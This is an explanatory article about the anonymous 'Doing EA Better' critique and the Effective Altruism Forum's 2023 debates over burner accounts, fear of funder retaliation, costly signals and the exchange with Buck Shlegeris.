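People might keep quiet even if retaliation is rare, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a researcher hopes for $80,000 in grants and fears that signing a critique would add 5 percentage points to the chance of losing it all. The expected loss from signing is $4,000, while the researcher gains almost nothing personally. If the critique improves the movement, everybody benefits whether or not it is signed. Gooen made a similar calculation about employees, asking whether an honest critique of even a nice manager is worth a roughly 3% chance of resentment.

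If a funder promises not to hold criticism against anyone, and the researcher trusts that promise enough to halve their estimate of the risk, the expected loss falls only to $2,000. This is why the authors could call funders truthful and still stay anonymous.

This calculation depends on the risk the researcher perceives. A researcher who wrongly believes in the 5% risk will keep quiet even if no funder has ever punished a critic, so silence could be widespread even if funders were entirely fair. The good experiences of open critics are also weak evidence about the true risk. Someone who expects a strong critique to bring in $10,000 worth of reputation will sign it despite the risk, so the people who sign will mostly be those who expected a welcome, and Halstead's success doesn't show how the others would have fared.

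### What would make them sign

In a later comment, ConcernedEAs said that they would probably stay anonymous until they saw "costly signals" that making deep critiques publicly would not damage people's careers, funding or social lives. A costly signal is an action that makes a promise believable because someone insincere would be unlikely to take it. They appreciated that influential people such as Buck Shlegeris were worried about growing anonymity, but said that expressing concern and promising that there was nothing to fear was not enough. They said the most important step would be a "radical" widening of the range of views among grantmakers and people who hire.

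Another example with invented numbers shows why they asked for a variety of funders and not just more of them. Say each of three funders has a 5% chance of turning someone down because of a critique. If they decide independently, the chance that all three do so is about 1 in 8,000. If they think alike, that chance could be close to 5%.

A funder might object that this condition is itself one of the reforms the authors wanted, and that they never said how much variety would be enough. An easier signal, suggested by a commenter on jenn's post, would be to give organisations that work on sensitive subjects longer funding, with some independent protection against non-renewal. A funder could do this without changing its staff, and a critic with three years of guaranteed income has much less to fear from signing. It would not persuade every critic to sign, though. One pseudonymous critic, who had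 written about sexual relationships within the movement, told ConcernedEAs that decentralising EA would not have led them to use their real name.

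## The argument over anonymous criticism

Anonymity protected ConcernedEAs, but it meant readers could not look up what the authors had got wrong before or what they stood to gain. How much this hinders readers depends on the kind of anonymity and the kind of claim.

### What readers can check

*The Ethics of Posting*, a pseudonymous Forum post from March 2023, sorts accounts by the reputation they carry. A lasting pseudonym builds up a record separate from the writer's life offline. Someone opens a burner account for one purpose and then abandons it. An anonymous post has no traceable identity behind it, and the Forum has hardly any of these. *The Ethics of Posting* doesn't discuss accounts shared by a group, like the one ConcernedEAs used.

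| Kind | Track record | Conflicts of interest | Number of people | Who pays for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous post | None | Hidden | Unknown | Nobody |
| Burner account | Almost none | Hidden unless disclosed | Unknown, and one person can run several | Nobody, since the owner was going to drop it anyway |
| Lasting pseudonym | Everything posted under that name | Partly visible from old posts | Usually one | The writer, who loses a reputation built over years |
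| Shared group account | Whatever the group has posted | Only what the group discloses | The group's word for it | The group, but no single member |

ConcernedEAs gave readers more to judge them by than a burner account would. They kept one name for months, answered critics at length and published an email address. They also disclosed that they depended on grants, their most obvious conflict of interest. But readers can't tell whether any of them had just been refused a grant, or ran a project that the proposed reforms would benefit.

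None of this matters much for an abstract argument. *The Ethics of Posting* describes how users of the message board 4chan solved an open problem in combinatorics while discussing anime, and mathematicians published the proof with credit to an anonymous poster. Much of *Doing EA Better* can also be assessed without knowing who wrote it. For example, anyone can check how the Forum weights votes.

Anonymous claims from personal experience are harder to check. ConcernedEAs said that they had seen grantmakers dismiss scientists for not being value-aligned enough, and they offered further detail as long as it identified nobody. That left little they could share, because in a movement of a few thousand people, most details that would let someone check a story would also identify whoever told it. If a named person says an EA organisation turned them down for having the wrong friends, people close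 to the situation can at least find out whether they applied, but readers can't check even that when the claim is anonymous.

This is a weak argument against publishing such claims, though it is a good reason not to rely on them. A commenter on *The Ethics of Posting* explained how an anonymous accusation can help even if nobody should act on it alone. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an employee anonymously accuses a prominent person of misconduct. Two others, who had each seen something odd and taken it for a one-off, recognise the pattern and say so, and a respected member of the community then investigates. The post's author asked whether this had ever worked. Another commenter cited a community that threw out a man after anonymous accounts of his behaviour appeared, even though one of its organisations had defended him. The author replied that insiders had known who wrote those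 accounts, and doubted that they would have worked nearly as well otherwise.

That suggests a compromise, which also came up in the comments on *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a February 2023 Forum post by a member called Quinn. A trusted third party could learn a critic's identity under a confidentiality agreement and confirm a few agreed facts, such as where the critic had worked. One commenter volunteered for the job. Such a person could have confirmed that ConcernedEAs really were about ten people and that most of them worked on existential risk, but there is no sign that the group tried this. Confirming those facts wouldn't have shown that grantmakers behaved as the group described, and the group would have had to find someone whom both it and its critics trusted.

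### Sockpuppets, private replies and named targets

A sockpuppet is an extra account used to fake support for one's own side. *The Ethics of Posting* says the community had caught two people using sockpuppets in campaigns against institutions they disliked. Its author guessed that a very small number of people ran a large share, possibly a majority, of the recent burner accounts making accusations, but admitted not knowing. Under Quinn's post, a commenter listed ten anonymous accounts, including ConcernedEAs, found in about five minutes of skimming. The list shows that anonymous posting was common that week, but not how many people were doing it.

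ConcernedEAs were an unusual case because about ten people posted through one account. Some of them presumably also had ordinary accounts and could have praised the post in the comments under their own names. There is no evidence that they did, but if the post had been signed, readers would have recognised them as its authors.

A commenter on Quinn's post thought such worries were overblown, because a correct anonymous view helps everyone and others can reply to a wrong one and explain the mistake. This reasoning is persuasive for arguments, but less so for stories about what happened in a meeting, because people who weren't there have no basis for a reply.

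Anonymity also makes private conversations more awkward. When someone who thought they might count as an EA leader asked ConcernedEAs what they wanted done, the group answered by direct message, and a reader objected. A leader may well speak more freely in private, and ConcernedEAs may have needed to mention things that would identify its members. Still, the group had written 20,000 words asking for more transparency in EA, and outsiders couldn't see what it was asking the leader for or who was asking.

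Another complaint was that the authors treated the people they criticised unfairly. A commenter accused them of bemoaning the need for pseudonyms while calling named individuals "worryingly close to racist, misogynistic, and even fascist ideas". The commenter called this cancel culture, and said that cancel culture is what drives people to use pseudonyms. The charge slightly misreads the quotation, which comes from a footnote. The authors applied those words to EA as a whole, then gave two people as examples: a blogger popular with EAs and a close associate of Bankman-Fried, who they said had spoken favourably of a euphemism for scientific racism. They linked to their sources, so readers could judge for themselves. But the commenter was right that there was an imbalance, because the two people had to answer for their views by name while the ten authors stayed anonymous.

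### Were people afraid of nothing?

Quinn's post is short and not very hostile. Quinn wrote that if people who use burner accounts are responding sensibly to their surroundings, that is a signal to fix the surroundings. Quinn added only that some comments from such accounts amounted to "actual cowardice".

One commenter worried about an information cascade, in which someone says that critics suffer for speaking openly, other critics hide their names, and their anonymity then seems to prove the first person right. Each new burner account makes the fear more convincing, although nobody has learned anything new about whether it is justified. Another commenter suggested that people also exaggerate their fear of professional retaliation, because readers sympathise more with that reason for anonymity than with wanting to avoid funny looks. The same person believed that EA institutions retaliate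 about as much as other white-collar employers, but knew only of cases with weightier causes than a Forum post, such as supporting a disfavoured institution.

Two commenters offered some reassurance. Peter Wildeford, who helped lead the research organisation Rethink Priorities, said it ignored applicants' Forum history and relied mainly on test tasks. Another commenter had criticised at least eight EA organisations over the years and guessed that they had personally benefited from it overall.

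Others reported the opposite. One, using a burner account, said that an influential senior EA had explicitly refused to support a project because of the writer's opinions, and that these could only have been criticisms of senior EAs and their organisations. The writer had not been anonymous at the time. Wildeford himself had been told by one person that they missed an opportunity because they were not a longtermist, which the organisation could have known only from their public writing, but he had no other source for the story.

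A commenter on *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, a Forum post from January 2023, used to think it was irrational to fear losing opportunities for criticising the movement. Then a central longtermist organisation immediately, and politely, rejected their application because they weren't convinced of longtermism. They had written a critique of it that later went into the movement's own handbook. The commenter concluded that people who feared losing opportunities had been "more correct than I previously thought". An organisation that wants its staff to believe in its mission isn't retaliating, but if half the jobs in a field require a belief, writing against that belief under your own name harms your job prospects even when everybody behaves well.

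ConcernedEAs joined the discussion under Quinn's post to state their condition for signing. Quinn suggested, with only about 25% confidence, that "the urge to be anonymous is a signal you don't belong here". Someone then asked whether Quinn would be less likely to hire the authors if they used their real names. "Plausibly, but who knows," Quinn replied, comparing it to a small company that avoids applicants who don't care about its product. Quinn didn't think this would rule them out of most projects, and wasn't claiming to speak for employers. Even so, the answer helped ConcernedEAs' case more than it hurt it, because Quinn was urging critics to use their names and had now said that doing so might lose these critics a job.

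A commenter called Robi offered to test whether criticizing EA leads grantmakers to give someone less. He would write a real grant proposal, ask several grantmakers how much they would give him, publish the most offensive criticism of EA he could honestly make (or at least argue convincingly), and then apply. If he got less than they had estimated, that would be evidence of a penalty. Another commenter pointed out that grantmakers could read about the plan on the Forum. Robi then proposed sending someone else, but nobody seems to have run the experiment. Even with a stranger, one application would prove little, since grantmakers' first estimates may be wrong for many reasons, but a few dozen would be informative.

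Some people also used burner accounts for reasons that EA funders could do nothing about. One user was happy to say controversial things at a local EA group and hid only from journalists and search engines. Another worked outside EA in a profession where reputation mattered, and changed accounts from time to time to avoid leaving clues. *Why People Use Burner Accounts* was posted on 8 February by someone who had used one in 2021 after becoming unhappy with the community. It gave more weight to reasons within EA, and its subtitle mentions blacklists and an "inner circle". The number of burner accounts is therefore a poor measure of how much people fear EA's funders.

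*Meetup*, an April Fools' Day post, joked about the subject by inviting readers to meet the movement's most prominent burner accounts in person. It scored 135 points, more than twice as many as *The Ethics of Posting*.

### Who should pay for honesty

*Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles* takes a harder line than Quinn did. Its author, a software engineer who had moved to Berkeley to work on the discussion site LessWrong, thought people overestimated the risks of open criticism, but wrote that even "assuming the worst, you should pay those costs". If a funder drops someone over an accurate criticism, the author argued, other funders can notice and respond only if the criticism was public. When people keep quiet to protect a grant, a funder that would punish criticism still appears to tolerate it.

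This is a good argument about what would be best for the movement, but it is less convincing as advice to an individual critic, who has little to gain personally. A commenter on *The Ethics of Posting* objected to a similar demand for courage, saying it was fine to ask for self-sacrifice but not to tell people that the alternative was silence. The Berkeley engineer partly agreed. At worst, they would have had to go back to a well-paid industry, and they admitted that many others did not have that option. They wanted the movement to support people who had suffered for careful criticism, perhaps with prizes for warnings that EAs had once ignored.

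In a post from the same winter on who is uncomfortable criticising whom, Ozzie Gooen placed some of the responsibility on those who receive the criticism. He had known several group houses whose official policy was to ask victims of sexual abuse to speak up. Few did, and many of the houses assumed all was well, but he later learned of serious incidents that had gone unreported because the victims didn't trust the people in charge. Gooen recommended asking potential critics directly how comfortable they felt, and using intermediaries to collect what they wouldn't say openly. He also had some sympathy for leaders, who look like bullies if they answer a weak criticism in public but can still act against the critic in private. He called this combination "catastrophic for trust building".

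### The exchange with Buck Shlegeris

Something close to what Gooen described had already happened publicly in the comments on *Doing EA Better*. Buck Shlegeris, who worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said he belonged to the social circle of powerful EAs without having much power himself. He asked how the post's authors expected it to change anything. If they wanted to persuade the people who run EA organisations, he argued, they should have found out why those people disagreed and addressed their reasons. If they hoped ordinary members would apply pressure, they needed to consider which members had any leverage. They could also start competing organisations, which he said he would respect far more than complaints.

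Shlegeris accepted that a tightly knit group leads many EA organisations. His main objection was that the post proposed that powerful EAs hand resources to people who disagreed with them, but barely discussed the drawbacks. He wrote that Open Philanthropy could also escape its echo chamber by giving half its money to "a randomly chosen Frenchman", but that this would be a terrible idea.

Several readers thought he was asking more of this post than anyone asks of other Forum posts. They were right, but his question was still useful, because the authors wanted many specific changes from a few busy people. He overlooked how much anonymity limited the authors' options. It is hard to found an organisation, hire staff or raise money without giving a name, so the course he respected most was mostly closed to them. They could still have done research. A commenter who worked on the Forum said that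 anyone could test in a weekend whether equal voting picked out the posts readers valued most, and that this would have been much more convincing than the article.

A critic who posts as weeatquince downvoted Shlegeris's comment, saying that it put all the work on people writing in their spare time instead of on those whose job was to improve the movement. Weeatquince also said the comment made them less inclined to write criticism themselves. Shlegeris told weeatquince that he would rather have the Forum "without your critical writing", because he found such posts unhelpful, distracting and unpleasant. He later explained that by "unpleasant" he meant their effect on discussion, not rudeness. He knew that he might put off some useful critics but thought the risk was worth taking.

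Another reader replied to Shlegeris in his own phrasing, writing that his comment made them less willing to encourage people to work with him, and then took it back. The reply was meant to show that if a newcomer told Shlegeris the Forum would be better without his writing, nothing would happen to him, but when a well-known figure says this about someone else, others may start to avoid that person. The reader predicted that comments like his would push people towards using alternative accounts.

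Shlegeris replied that saying a piece of writing makes the Forum worse doesn't mean thinking badly of its writer. He did lower his opinion of people whose posts showed poor judgement or integrity, but a single piece seldom changed it much, and he was quick to forgive. He thought people in EA worry too much about this. The distinction is real but not very reassuring, because critics can read public judgements of their writing but have to guess what people privately think of them.

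In fairness, Shlegeris said under his own name what others may only have thought. One commenter pointed out that he would otherwise probably have said nothing, and that reformers should be glad to know how people like him saw things. Shlegeris also listed what he might come to regret, including dismissing arguments without explaining why and not being open about his aim. After hearing this, weeatquince suggested that the two of them write a post together on how to give and receive criticism.

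### What changed afterwards

Most of what followed fell short of the costly signals that ConcernedEAs wanted to see before they would sign their names. In January 2023 Catherine Low, of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, offered to hear people's worries. Her offer was kind, and perhaps useful to someone with a specific problem, but ConcernedEAs had already said that this sort of assurance was not enough.

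Later that year, Julia Wise of the same team worked with Gooen and Sam Donald on possible reforms to EA organisations, and the project produced advice on whistleblowing. Such advice can help an employee who has discovered misconduct, but it does little for someone who thinks longtermism is a mistake and needs a grant from longtermists.

The Forum changed somewhat more, mainly to keep discussions in order. In January 2023 its moderators began testing a system that hid new users' comments until someone had checked them, which makes burner accounts a little less convenient. They also banned a new account for a month over a four-word comment saying that genetic determinism is true. As another user observed, banning an apparent throwaway account mostly just stops its owner from replying to critics. Before Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023, West wrote in *Ben West's Shortform* that the moderation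 team had grown from three people to six since FTX's bankruptcy and had new processes for handling surges of heated discussion. Having more moderators may make it less unpleasant to publish criticism, but moderators don't decide who gets funding.

Under Quinn's post, the philosopher Michael Plant dismissed leaders' promises not to punish disagreement as cheap talk. Another commenter replied that GiveWell had liked Plant's own criticism so much that it started a contest to get more and gave him tens of thousands of dollars. This was the best candidate for a costly signal, and it predated "Doing EA Better". Plant answered that costly signals can reduce fear without removing it. A third commenter distinguished technical criticism, such as finding a flaw in a method, from criticism of office politics, such as pointing out a conflict of interest. GiveWell had paid for the first kind, but ConcernedEAs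 mostly feared the consequences of the second.

No major funder appears to have announced protection for grantees who criticise it, or a change in its grantmakers on anything like the scale the authors wanted. Members have kept discussing the underlying questions, though less heatedly. A Forum poll in April 2025 asked whether EAs should elect some of their leaders. In March 2026, the fourth part of a series about what effective altruists do well covered criticism and linked to *Doing EA Better*. None of the post's authors seems to have come forward publicly.
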